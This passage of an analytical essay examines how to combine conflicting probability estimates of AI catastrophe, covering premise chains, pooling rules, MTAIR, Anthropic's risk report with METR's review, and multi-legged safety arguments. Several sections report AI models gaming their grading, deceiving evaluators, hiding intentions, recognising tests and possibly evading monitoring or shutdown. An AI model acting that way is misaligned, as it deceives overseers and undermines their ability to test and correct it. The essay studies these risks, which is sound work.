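Suppose, for example, that humanity survives only if six conditions all hold: every leading developer takes the problem seriously, alignment methods work on more capable systems, tests catch deception, governments enforce safety rules, nobody steals and misuses a dangerous system, and these protections last. Giving each condition a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, sounds optimistic, but the chance that all six hold is then only 0.9⁶, or about 53%. That leaves a 47% risk of catastrophe, compared with Carlsmith's 5%.

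| Probability given to each of six steps | Risk if all six are needed for catastrophe | Risk if all six are needed for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 26% | 74% |
| 90% | 53% | 47% |
| 95% | 74% | 26% |
| 99% | 94% | 6% |

For the survival chain to match Carlsmith's figure, each condition would have to be about 99.1% likely. Few people can tell whether they are 90% or 99% sure that safety rules will work, yet that difference, applied to every condition in the chain, changes the risk from 47% to 6%.

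A person can't consistently put the risk of the same event at both 5% and 47%. If she finds both sets of inputs reasonable, at least one of her judgments is wrong, or the two chains describe different events. The second framing is useful because it reveals the conflict. Averaging the two figures would not tell her which input to change.

### Whether survival needs everything to go right

The 47% holds only if failing any one condition is fatal, an objection Carlsmith made to Soares's example. Humanity might have less than 20 years and still survive, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the problem. If only one failure in five leads to catastrophe, the six-condition chain gives a risk of 47% × 0.2, or about 9%. If one in nine does, the risk is about 5%, the same as Carlsmith's estimate.

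The two framings differ mainly in their estimates of how often people recover after something important has gone wrong. History gives some support to the optimistic view, since humanity has so far got through the threats it has faced without a complete plan for any of them. Carlsmith notes that nuclear accidents led several countries to cut back on nuclear power, and that fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950.

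Soares (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He thinks that to avoid it, people must solve the technical problem, the organisations that build AI must handle it safely, and someone must find a way to use it that stops others from destroying the world. He describes most of the possible outcomes as ruin, with only a narrow range leading to survival.

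The number of developers is a strong reason to take this framing seriously. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them will is about 40%. Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report and put the risk at 30%, thought that the six premises lead readers to neglect this. He thought they picture a particular system or group of systems taking over, when they should ask how likely the world is to reach a state in which nobody deploys a system capable of taking over. He compared such a state to a position in a board game from which a player can be fairly confident of winning.

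Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters and that his report could have emphasised it more. But he thought estimating the chance of a good future was too broad a task, because it would also have to cover people misusing aligned AI, catastrophes unrelated to AI, and futures that are merely disappointing. Lifland replied that one could leave all those out and still ask which states would be stable enough to prevent a takeover. Both framings would then address the same event.

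A survival chain can also make the risk look too high. Harms gives an example in which humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in every year of the next century. Someone who says "99%" for each year because it sounds like a safe answer ends up with a 63% chance of catastrophe. A person who knows nothing particular about the year 2093 has no good reason to choose 99% over 99.9%, yet 99.9% would put the risk below 10%.

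### Letting alignment race against catastrophe

The only date in Carlsmith's premises is 2070, the deadline for everything to happen. The premises don't include the possibility that researchers permanently solve alignment before a dangerous system causes a catastrophe. This omission matters even if researchers are likely to finish too late.

Suppose that the catastrophe is equally likely to come in 2050 or 2060 if nothing prevents it, and that the solution is equally likely to come in 2055 or 2065. If the four possible pairs of dates are equally likely, the estimated risk is 75%, because the solution comes first in only one pair, 2055 for the solution and 2060 for the catastrophe. Using only the average dates, 2055 for the catastrophe and 2060 for the solution, would give an estimate of 100%, because the solution would come too late.

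In 2023, a modeller with a background in health economics built a fuller version of this race, using a survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Their median date for a catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. With a fixed chain of steps like Carlsmith's, the survey answers gave a 9.8% risk of catastrophe from AI that nobody controls. When the modeller drew dates at random from the answers and ran the race thousands of times, the risk fell to 6.7%.

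The probabilities of the individual steps stayed the same, so the change came from the structure. Lowering premise 3 from 40% to about 27% would reduce Carlsmith's product by the same proportion.

Part of the fall has nothing to do with alignment. The model includes other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and a permanent world dictatorship, and if one of them happens first, AI can no longer be the cause, though humanity is no safer. The model also treats alignment as a single discovery that ends the danger, and assumes that time is the main thing researchers need. If the solution comes in stages, or if some developers ignore it, the benefit could be smaller.

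The 6.7% estimate is therefore not better than the 9.8% one in every respect. The modeller chose to add a way of escaping catastrophe, which can only lower the estimated risk. Adding the number of competing developers would probably have raised it. A fairly ordinary structural choice can change the answer by a third, although people who discuss these estimates mostly argue about the numbers rather than the structure.

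### What uncertainty does to a chain

The same modeller had earlier used the survey to argue that the risk was much lower than most people in the field believed. To account for how unsure people are about each step, the modeller built 5,000 chains, taking the answer for each step from a randomly chosen respondent and multiplying the answers together. Over half of the chains gave a risk below 3%, and the headline estimate was 1.6%, but the plain average of the 5,000 results was about 9.6%.

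A two-step chain shows where the gap comes from. If each step has a probability of 50%, the product is 25%. Now suppose the right figure for each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The product then has a 25% chance of being 1%, a 50% chance of being 9% and a 25% chance of being 81%. The mean is still 25%, but the median is only 9%, because the product is high only when both probabilities are high.

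The effect reverses when the chain lists the conditions for humanity's survival. If two conditions must both hold, and the right probability for each is again 10% or 90%, the risk has a 25% chance of being 99%, a 50% chance of being 91% and a 25% chance of being 19%.

| | Risk if each step is exactly 50% | Mean risk if each step is 10% or 90% | Median risk if each step is 10% or 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
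| Catastrophe needs both steps | 25% | 25% | 9% |
| Survival needs both steps | 75% | 75% | 91% |

Uncertainty lowers the median in the first framing and raises it in the second, but it doesn't make the world safer or more dangerous in either. Someone who thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1% or 81% should bet as if it were 41%, the mean. A team that added uncertainty to each of Carlsmith's premises found the same pattern. The median fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed.

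The low results do matter for some questions. The modeller had borrowed the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. They wanted to know how likely it is that the number of civilisations is very low, which depends on the spread. If a coin toss decided whether the galaxy would contain ten billion civilisations or only ours, the average would be about five billion, but we would still have a half chance of being alone. For the probability of a single catastrophe, however, the mean is the right summary.

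The mean stays the same only if the uncertainties about the steps are independent. For two steps with uncertain probabilities *x* and *y*,

*mean of xy = (mean of x) × (mean of y) + covariance of x and y.*

The covariance is positive if *x* tends to be high when *y* is high. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo's answers suggest that the covariance is often positive, since one of them was more pessimistic about every step. Mixing different people's answers at random removes it. Suppose one person gives 10% to each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives 0.0001% and 94%, which average 47%. If someone instead picks one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average product is only 2.6%.

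The effect in the survey was smaller but still large. The average risk was 17.3% when the modeller multiplied each respondent's own answers together, and 9.6% when the modeller multiplied answers from different people.

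## How have several framings of AI risk been combined?

Two chains of reasonable-looking steps can lead to estimates of 5% and 47% for the same risk. Researchers have several ways to reach one judgment from conflicting estimates like these. A 2023 project set out to do this for whole framings of AI catastrophe, but it got only as far as the first framing.

### MTAIR's competing experts

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) aimed to collect detailed models of AI catastrophe, including ones that contradict each other, and to treat them like the opinions of competing experts. In 2023 the team published an interactive model that anyone could run in a browser. Its only detailed framing was Carlsmith's six premises, which the team combined with several much rougher arguments.

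The rough arguments take an outside view. They ignore how a catastrophe would unfold and ask how similar claims have turned out. The team considered five classes of comparison:

- new species that displaced older ones, as humans did
- earlier arguments that humanity faced extinction
- claims that the present century is the most important in history
- long-range predictions by futurists
- predictions that some technology would transform society

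The first of these arguments suggests a high risk, while the poor record of past predictions of doom suggests a low one. The user rates the risk that such arguments suggest by themselves, from 0 (no risk) to 1 (certain catastrophe), and then sets the weights. The outside view always has a weight of 1, so giving Carlsmith's chain a weight of 3 makes it count three times as much. Within the chain, the user can also decide how much to trust each of Carlsmith's reviewers.

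If the chain gives 5% and the outside view gives 20%, their ordinary weighted average is 8.75% when the chain counts three times as much and 12.5% when the two count equally. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights. They pointed out that financial markets were not behaving as if transformative AI was near, and that few outsiders had examined the arguments for the risk closely.

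The 20% is harder to defend than the weights. It is a rating of how worrying the history of failed predictions is, and it has no breakdown comparable to the six probabilities behind Carlsmith's figure, which a critic can dispute one at a time. Of two people who agree about that history, one could easily choose 1% and the other 20%.

The team knew that the form of Carlsmith's chain might bias the result. They suggested comparing it with a model in which survival requires several things to go right, or with a shorter version of the chain, but the published model included neither. A second framing would have been useful because Carlsmith's fourth premise requires AI systems to cause a trillion dollars of damage on the way to taking over. Workshop participants thought this fitted some scenarios badly, such as one where people hand a system more and more power and it gains its resources legally.

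MTAIR also expresses the hope that models like it would help opponents find out where they disagree. Its example is a model for deciding what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara. Environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies had been at an impasse for decades, and after the model refocused their discussions, 20 of the 22 organisations agreed on a plan. But they only had to agree on what to do, and people can do that without agreeing on the probability of an unprecedented event.

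### Two rules for pooling 5% and 47%

A pooling rule is a formula that combines several probabilities for one event into one. The simplest is the plain average, which for 5% and 47% is 26%.

Another common rule is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 5% becomes 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and 47% becomes 0.47/0.53, or 0.887. Their geometric mean is the square root of their product, 0.216. Converting back to a probability gives 0.216/1.216, or about 18%.

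The plain average is correct if exactly one of the two framings is right and each is equally likely to be. The risk is then half of 5% plus half of 47%, or 26%. Someone who trusts one framing more can give it more weight. The assumption that exactly one is right is harder to justify, because both framings may leave out something important.

The geometric mean makes more sense if both framings are imperfect readings of the same evidence. A fact that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't doubles the odds of catastrophe. Because evidence multiplies odds in this way, the geometric mean averages the strength of the evidence under the two framings. Statisticians call this method logarithmic pooling.

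The two rules differ in whether the order of combining and updating estimates matters. Suppose someone learns a fact that is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming. Her two estimates rise from 5% to 9.5% and from 47% to 64%, and their average is now 37%. If she had averaged first and then updated the 26%, she would have got 41%. The geometric mean gives 30% in either order, a property called external Bayesianity. She can make the average consistent too by also updating the weights. The fact was more likely under the pessimistic framing, so that framing's weight should rise from 50% to 58%, which makes the average 41% in either order.

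The geometric mean has a different weakness, which matters more for this subject. Suppose the two framings also split the catastrophe into a sudden and a gradual takeover.

| | Sudden takeover | Gradual takeover | No catastrophe | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First framing | 4% | 1% | 95% | 5% |
| Second framing | 7% | 40% | 53% | 47% |
| Plain average | 5.5% | 20.5% | 74% | 26% |
| Geometric mean, scaled to add up to 100% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 85.9% | 14% |

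The plain average gives a total risk of 26% whether or not she divides the catastrophe. The geometric mean falls from 18% to 14% when she divides it, although the total under each framing stays the same. People combine framings partly to make their answer depend less on how they happened to divide the problem, and the geometric mean brings back some of that dependence.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to extreme estimates. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002%, while Soares's probabilities for his three premises multiplied to 77%. The plain average of those two figures is about 38%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.08%. If one framing gave a risk of exactly zero, the pooled figure would be zero regardless of the other estimates.

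The plain average is probably the better default for combining whole framings, which usually disagree about what belongs in the model. The geometric mean suits estimates from several people who have worked through the same framing but read the evidence a little differently. There are no past AI catastrophes to test either choice on.

### When to push the result towards 0 or 1

Some forecasters pool their probabilities and then move the result further from 50%, which is called extremising. A common method is to raise the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. With a power of 2, the pooled odds of 0.216 become 0.047, a probability of about 4.5%, which is lower than either of the original figures.

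A combined estimate can reasonably be more extreme than every individual estimate when people have different information. Suppose two analysts both start at 50%, and each reads a different confidential report that moves her to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the reports are independent evidence, someone who read both should have odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. Both pooling rules would leave the answer at 80%. But if the analysts had read the same report, 80% would be correct and extremising would make them overconfident.

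The usual formula also moves the answer away from 50%, as if everyone had started there. Suppose two analysts both thought a disaster had a 1% chance, and each then found separate evidence that raised her estimate to 5%. Their combined evidence should raise it further, to about 22%. Squaring the odds would instead cut it to 0.3%, because the formula treats an estimate of 5% as evidence against the disaster.

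The main evidence for extremising in this field is the Good Judgment Project's success with it, and that success may have been luck. The project could at least adjust its formula as results came in.

People who judge AI risk mostly read the same arguments and experiments, and they don't agree on a starting probability. The 4.5% is therefore the least supported of the three figures obtained by pooling 5% and 47%.

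### The Digital Consciousness Model

The most elaborate attempt to pool rival frameworks is about whether AI systems have subjective experience, rather than about AI risk. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) describes a model built mainly at the research organisation Rethink Priorities. Experts disagree about what consciousness is, so the model contains 13 stances, each with its own criteria for what counts as evidence. Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, which associates consciousness with a central store that broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes. Others are informal, such as the view that a system is probably conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person.

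The model starts with 206 fairly specific indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds or solving a certain kind of visual puzzle. Experts estimate the probability that each AI system or animal has each indicator. The indicators are evidence about 20 broader features, including attention and intelligence, often through narrower subfeatures. The features are then evidence for or against consciousness, and the strength of that evidence is set separately for each stance.

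The model starts every system with a one in six chance of being conscious, or odds of 0.2. If a stance treats a feature as strong support for consciousness and as rare in systems that are not conscious, finding that feature multiplies the odds by about 6.7, to 1.34, which is a probability of 57%. If the feature is absent, the odds are multiplied by about 0.3, which gives a probability of 6%. The model repeats this for all the relevant features, and runs hundreds of times with different combinations of indicators to allow for the experts' uncertainty.

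Shiller and colleagues applied the model to language models from 2024, chickens, humans and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. They then combined the 13 stances, once with equal weights and once with weights based on how plausible 13 consciousness experts found each stance.

| System | Lowest stance | Highest stance | Combined, equal weights | Combined, expert weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
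| 2024 language models | 2% | 57% | 8% | 8% |
| Chickens | 20% | 82% | 47% | 49% |
| Humans | 60% | 96% | 85% | 85% |

No stance gave ELIZA more than 3%, and its overall probability was 0.6%. For the language models, four stances ended above the starting probability and nine below it. The highest was a stance whose criterion is complex, richly connected thinking. The lowest were one whose criterion is similarity to living organisms and one that attributes consciousness to electromagnetic fields.

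Shiller and colleagues warn against concluding that these language models have an 8% chance of being conscious, because that figure depends heavily on the starting probability. They chose that starting probability partly because it made the differences between systems easy to see. They have more confidence in the direction and strength of the evidence, which multiplied the language models' odds of being conscious by about 0.43. If that factor stayed the same, someone who started at 50% would end at about 30%.

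The 8% is also a median, the middle value of the results from all the runs. The plain average of the 13 stances must be higher, at more than 9%, because one stance gave 57%, three others gave more than 17%, and none gave less than about 2%. The gap is small here, but a median can stay low even when a minority of frameworks give much higher answers, just as it can for chains of uncertain steps.

### Who gets a vote among the stances

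The choice of weights can change the results a lot, even though the two sets used here gave almost the same ones. Those sets were close because the experts disagreed so much that their average ratings were fairly similar, although the stance based on biological similarity got about three times the weight of the one based on electromagnetic fields. Someone who gave all the weight to biological similarity would put the language models at 2%, while someone who gave it all to complex thinking would put them at 57%. The survey covered 13 experts and was only a pilot.

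When theories are weighted equally, the result depends on who chose them. Recurrent processing theory appears in two versions and so counts twice, much as near-copies do in a climate ensemble. Panpsychism, the view that consciousness is present throughout nature, gets no weight. Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that averaging assumes a complete list, and that the correct theory may be one nobody has thought of. They considered reserving some weight for an unknown theory, but had no basis for deciding how much to reserve or what the theory would imply about any system.

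The stances aren't independent either, because they share the experts' answers about the indicators and the settings that link those indicators to the features. An expert who wrongly thinks that language models have stable preferences would raise the result for every stance that treats preferences as important. The model may also count the same evidence twice, because it treats indicators of the same feature as unrelated once the feature is known.

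Unlike a model of AI catastrophe, this model can be checked against a case with a known answer. Humans are conscious, so its result of 85% for them shows that the indicators leave something out. Shiller and colleagues note that we know we are conscious through introspection, which isn't among the indicators. At the other end, ELIZA's result shows that the stances more favourable to language models don't favour every program that can hold a conversation.

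### Anthropic's eight claims and METR's review

AI companies that assess their own models tend to combine arguments in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published in August, rests its assessment of misalignment on eight claims. Most of them belong to one of three arguments:

- Limited capabilities: the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly.
- Alignment: the misalignment that Anthropic knows about would do little harm, and severe hidden misalignment that affects everything a model does is very unlikely.
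- Safeguards: if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other measures would probably limit the harm.

Another claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, meaning that the list of routes to disaster isn't missing an important one. This assumption is only implicit in most estimates.

Each of these arguments describes a separate barrier to catastrophe, so averaging them would be wrong. Multiplying the barriers' individual chances of failing would be wrong too, because a model good at acting covertly might also be able to fool alignment tests and avoid monitoring.

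Anthropic also pools evidence within the alignment argument. It gives four reasons to doubt that its models have severe, pervasive hidden misalignment. It says that two of them make such misalignment "unlikely", two make it "somewhat unlikely", and all four together make it "very unlikely". This is a verbal form of extremising, because the combined judgement is more confident than any of the separate ones, and it is reasonable only if the four reasons draw on different evidence. Two of the reasons, experience with earlier models and the alignment tests on the current ones, would both be weaker if models often recognised when someone was testing them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the report's limitations.

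In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of the evaluation group METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

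The verdict therefore rested mostly on one argument, which gets weaker as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, points out that Anthropic had already raised its rating of the risk from "very low" to "low". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the danger from AI systems that do AI research. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

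METR's agreement on misalignment adds less than a fully independent assessment would. Jurkovic and colleagues relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it made no redactions and they didn't change any conclusions. For one of the arguments, examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

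### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

A single number can't show whether people understand a risk well or know almost nothing about it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes reporting two numbers instead, belief and plausibility. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen, and plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. The difference between the two is the degree of ignorance about the risk.

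In Lohn's first example, someone has seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. One side definitely has a star, so her belief that the next roll will show a star is 1/6. Two sides definitely don't, so its plausibility is 4/6. The difference of 3/6 is her ignorance about the sides she hasn't seen. If she has to give a probability, she might say 1/3, because one of the three sides she has seen has a star.

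Combining experts' estimates is harder. Suppose one expert is 15% confident that AI will cause a catastrophe, another is 20% confident, and their evidence is independent. The combined estimate depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean.

The remaining weights, 0.85 and 0.80, might stand for what the experts don't know. The experts then have some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, so its plausibility is 100%. The weight on both experts' evidence failing is 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68, which leaves a combined belief of 32% in a catastrophe.

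Or the experts might be 85% and 80% confident that there will be no catastrophe. They then agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.20, or 0.03, and on safety with a weight of 0.85 × 0.80, or 0.68. The other 0.29 is conflict, where one expert's evidence contradicts the other's. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the remaining weights, while Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

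| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experts don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| The experts expect no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4% | 4% |
| The experts expect no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

When the experts' assessments include no ignorance, Dempster's rule multiplies their odds, as does extremising two forecasts with a power of 2. For 5% and 47%, it would give the same 4.5%, with the same hidden starting point of 50%. If the remaining 95% and 53% represented ignorance instead, the belief would be about 50% and the plausibility 100%. Lohn calls it an important shortcoming that techniques can give such different results. When experts have interpreted the same evidence differently, he recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives a result between their assessments.

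The method is more convincing as a way to find out what people disagree about. In one study, a group of sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1%, and a concerned group put it at 25%. Lohn shows that both groups could have the same 0.05% belief in a catastrophe. He calculates the probability by dividing the evidence for a catastrophe by all the evidence for and against it. The sceptics would reach 0.1% if they had 49.95% confidence in safety and counted the other 50% as ignorance. The concerned group would reach 25% if they had only 0.15% confidence in safety and counted the other 99.8% as ignorance. The groups would then disagree about the case for safety and about how much anyone knows. Nobody asked them for these figures, so this is only a possibility.

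Plausibility is less useful for setting priorities, because almost any danger that nobody has studied will have little evidence against it and so a plausibility near 100%. Lohn's practical advice doesn't depend on the mathematics, though. He suggests that policymakers who ask for a probability also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

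### Ranges and storylines

Someone with two framings could also report the range of the two estimates, 5% to 47%, without pooling them, as some climate researchers do with their models' results.

Whether that is enough depends on the decision. Suppose a safety measure is worthwhile if the risk is above 2%. Both framings put the risk above that threshold, so there is no need to pool them. But if the measure is so expensive that the threshold is 20%, the framings lead to different decisions, and so do the pooling rules. The plain average of 26% is above the threshold, while the geometric mean of 18% is below it. It would then be better to investigate why the framings differ than to base the decision on the choice of formula.

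Other climate researchers use storylines, which are physically consistent accounts of how events could unfold. They might take a storm that once flooded a town and simulate it over a warmer sea. This shows how much more rain the storm would bring and whether the town's defences would hold, without an estimate of how often such storms will occur. Researchers can also write several storylines for a region, such as one in which the winter storm track moves north and one in which it moves south. Averaging the two might suggest that little will change, when the region needs to prepare for either more rain or less.

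The same applies to AI. In one storyline, a company's model hides its aims until it can act on them. In another, people gradually hand over decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back. A government could ask which of its plans would work in each case. Better tests for deception would help in the first but might do little in the second, and averaging the two probabilities would not show this difference.

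Detailed storylines are known to seem more likely than they are. For this reason, Tetlock's experts overestimated the chance that Canada would break up. Storylines are therefore safer for testing plans than for judging how likely a catastrophe is. Someone choosing between preventing an AI catastrophe and preventing a pandemic will still need some idea of the probabilities.

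## Does the precedent carry over to alignment?

Combining models helps climate scientists and forecasters because the models answer the same question, their errors partly differ, and people can check at least some results. Judgments of alignment risk often have none of these advantages.

### Answers to different questions

Every model in CMIP produces a temperature for each cell of its grid, but many framings of AI risk produce no number. *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, a forum post, looked for numerical models of the whole path to an AI catastrophe and found only Carlsmith's. Other numerical models have appeared since, but many threat models still describe how a catastrophe could happen without giving probabilities.

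Even when two framings give numbers, the numbers may describe different events. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years, with either fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left billions of people alive and prosperous, Carlsmith would probably count that as an existential catastrophe, but it wouldn't meet the Institute's definition.

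How much the two groups disagreed depended heavily on the event they were forecasting. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. The Institute also asked about a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including large falls in population and very low well-being. For that question, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%.

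People can solve much of this problem by agreeing on a question first, as climate scientists did when they set up CMIP. But some framings don't fit the question. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, defend the view that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did, because its effects depend on how people deploy it. Their opponents often ask them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that forecasting such scenarios makes sense only within their opponents' worldview, since people and institutions could still bring about very different futures. If an organiser made them give a probability anyway, readers might learn little about their framing from it.

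### A short and uneven record

Climate models share physics that scientists have tested in laboratories, and modellers can check the models against past climate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that there is no stable scientific consensus on the most advanced AI systems because of rapid change. There are also no past AI catastrophes to check a framing against. However, some framings make predictions about the near future, and a few of these predictions have been tested.

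The clearest success is the prediction that AI systems would learn to game their grading. The *Threat Model Literature Review* describes two threat models, by Cotra and Ngo, in which systems come to understand their training and learn to score well by deceiving their evaluators. Ngo's examples include falsifying experimental data and playing down evidence of mistakes. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) reports that researchers have since seen models game their grading in real training environments and then become badly misaligned in other ways. The 2026 survey *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* also finds that deceptive behaviour is emerging and is increasingly hard to detect in advance.

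Seeing models game their grades is stronger evidence for Cotra's and Ngo's threat models if the alternatives made it unlikely. If it had a 90% chance under a pessimistic framing and a 60% chance under an optimistic one, seeing it happen multiplies the odds of the pessimistic framing over the optimistic one by only 1.5. An optimist can also accept that models cheat and still expect developers to catch and correct them.

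Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put probabilities on three threat models in early 2024 and compared them with the evidence almost two years later.

| How training could produce a misaligned system | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Evidence by November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text is enough by itself | 5–10% | Larger models have not shown this, and he lowered the figure to 1–5% |
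| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | This has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world favours systems that seek power | 20–25% | Hardly tested, because companies had done little such training |

The threat model that worried Hubinger most therefore has the least evidence for or against it. He also notes that the misaligned models seen so far tend to write their bad intentions into their visible reasoning, and he expects later ones to hide them better. His assessment is a useful example of how to check predictions against evidence, although the predictions were his own.

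A framing can also be right about the technology and wrong about its effects on society. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like was "eerily accurate" on AI's technical progress. But most of its predictions about AI's effects on society were wrong even in direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Estimates of catastrophe need both kinds of prediction, so a good record on technical progress doesn't show that the whole estimate is good.

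Rival framings may also make nearly the same predictions for the next few years. In July 2025, supporters of Narayanan and Kapoor's view attended a workshop with supporters of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then improves very quickly. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none, according to Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, though the *AI 2027* side only barely expected this. If new algorithms count as science, both sides made the same mistake, since Anthropic reported in October 2026 that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of a new method for a famous logic problem.

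Waiting for more results may not resolve much of the disagreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its two groups to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

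Without a track record, people who prefer a single framing also can't show that it is the best one, or that the other framings share too many of its errors to be worth adding.

### How much a second argument adds

The people who develop these framings often know and read one another. Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, funded the Forecasting Research Institute's project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. At an event in 2024, Ngo noticed that the speakers disagreed about many things but all treated misuse and misalignment as separate risks.

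Engineers face a similar problem when they use two arguments to show that a system is safe. Regulators call this a multi-legged argument, and engineers used one for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) works out how much confidence a second argument, or leg, adds.

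Suppose an engineer wants to show that a safety system fails less than once in a thousand uses. Her evidence is test results, so she has to assume that the tests resemble real use. There is a 10% chance that this assumption is false, and in that case she cautiously treats the claim as false too. If the assumption is true, there is still a 10% chance that the claim is false, because she could run only a limited number of tests. Her total doubt is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, so she can be 81% confident in the claim.

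She then adds a second argument that is just as good but has a different assumption. She cautiously supposes that two sound arguments are no better than one, so the second helps only when the first one's assumption is false. If *a* is the doubt that remains with a sound argument and *r* is the chance that both assumptions are false, her total doubt is

*a*(1 − *r*) + *r*.

With *a* at 10%, her confidence depends on how often the two assumptions fail together.

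| If the first assumption is false, chance that the second is too | Chance that both are false | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% |
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 5% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 10% | 81% |

A second argument with a 50% chance of failing alongside the first provides more than half the benefit of an independent one. If the assumptions always fail together, the second argument adds nothing. Bloomfield and Littlewood think some dependence is likely, because discovering that one assumption is false suggests that the engineers don't understand the system well.

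The calculation also applies to framings that agree. Two reasons for thinking a model is safe could fail together if both depend on the same tests and the model can recognise those tests.

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model with two arguments. One relies on test results and assumes there is a reliable way to tell whether each test succeeded. The other is a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, and it assumes the specification is correct. In one example, each argument alone left a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together left 4.5%. But in that example the two assumptions were less likely to both be false than if they had been independent (10% compared with 17.5%).

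In another example, where the assumptions tended to fail together, the tests alone left 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduced it only to 6.2%.

When the assumptions were very strongly linked, a successful proof slightly lowered confidence. In this model, a proof that software meets a faulty specification always succeeds, so a successful proof makes a faulty specification a little more likely. If a team that got the specification wrong probably also got its test checks wrong, the proof casts doubt on the test results too. Littlewood and Wright don't know whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce this result.

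They also found a case in which good test results alone lowered confidence in the claim. It fell from 99.6% to 66.8% after 17,921 tests without a failure, because the chance that the checks were faulty had risen from 0.6% to 47%. They had used a computer to search for such surprising cases, so this one isn't typical. But the same reasoning applies to a long series of perfect alignment tests, which could mean either that a model is aligned or that it can tell when someone is testing it. Hubinger reports signs that models are getting better at detecting tests.

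Overlap is therefore a reason to choose framings carefully rather than to use only one. Bloomfield and Littlewood suggest designing the second argument to avoid the known weaknesses of the first. The second argument would probably have to rest on weaker assumptions, so it would need more evidence. People can list the assumptions behind two framings without waiting for a catastrophe, even if they can only guess how likely the assumptions are to fail together. The list won't include assumptions nobody has noticed. Bloomfield and Littlewood cite research showing that physicists were overconfident about the values of physical constants for more than a century, despite having many independent laboratories.

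### Averages that no theory supports

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a middle position between their view and *AI 2027* makes sense. They argue that each is a coherent account of how technology affects society, so mixing them risks producing an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

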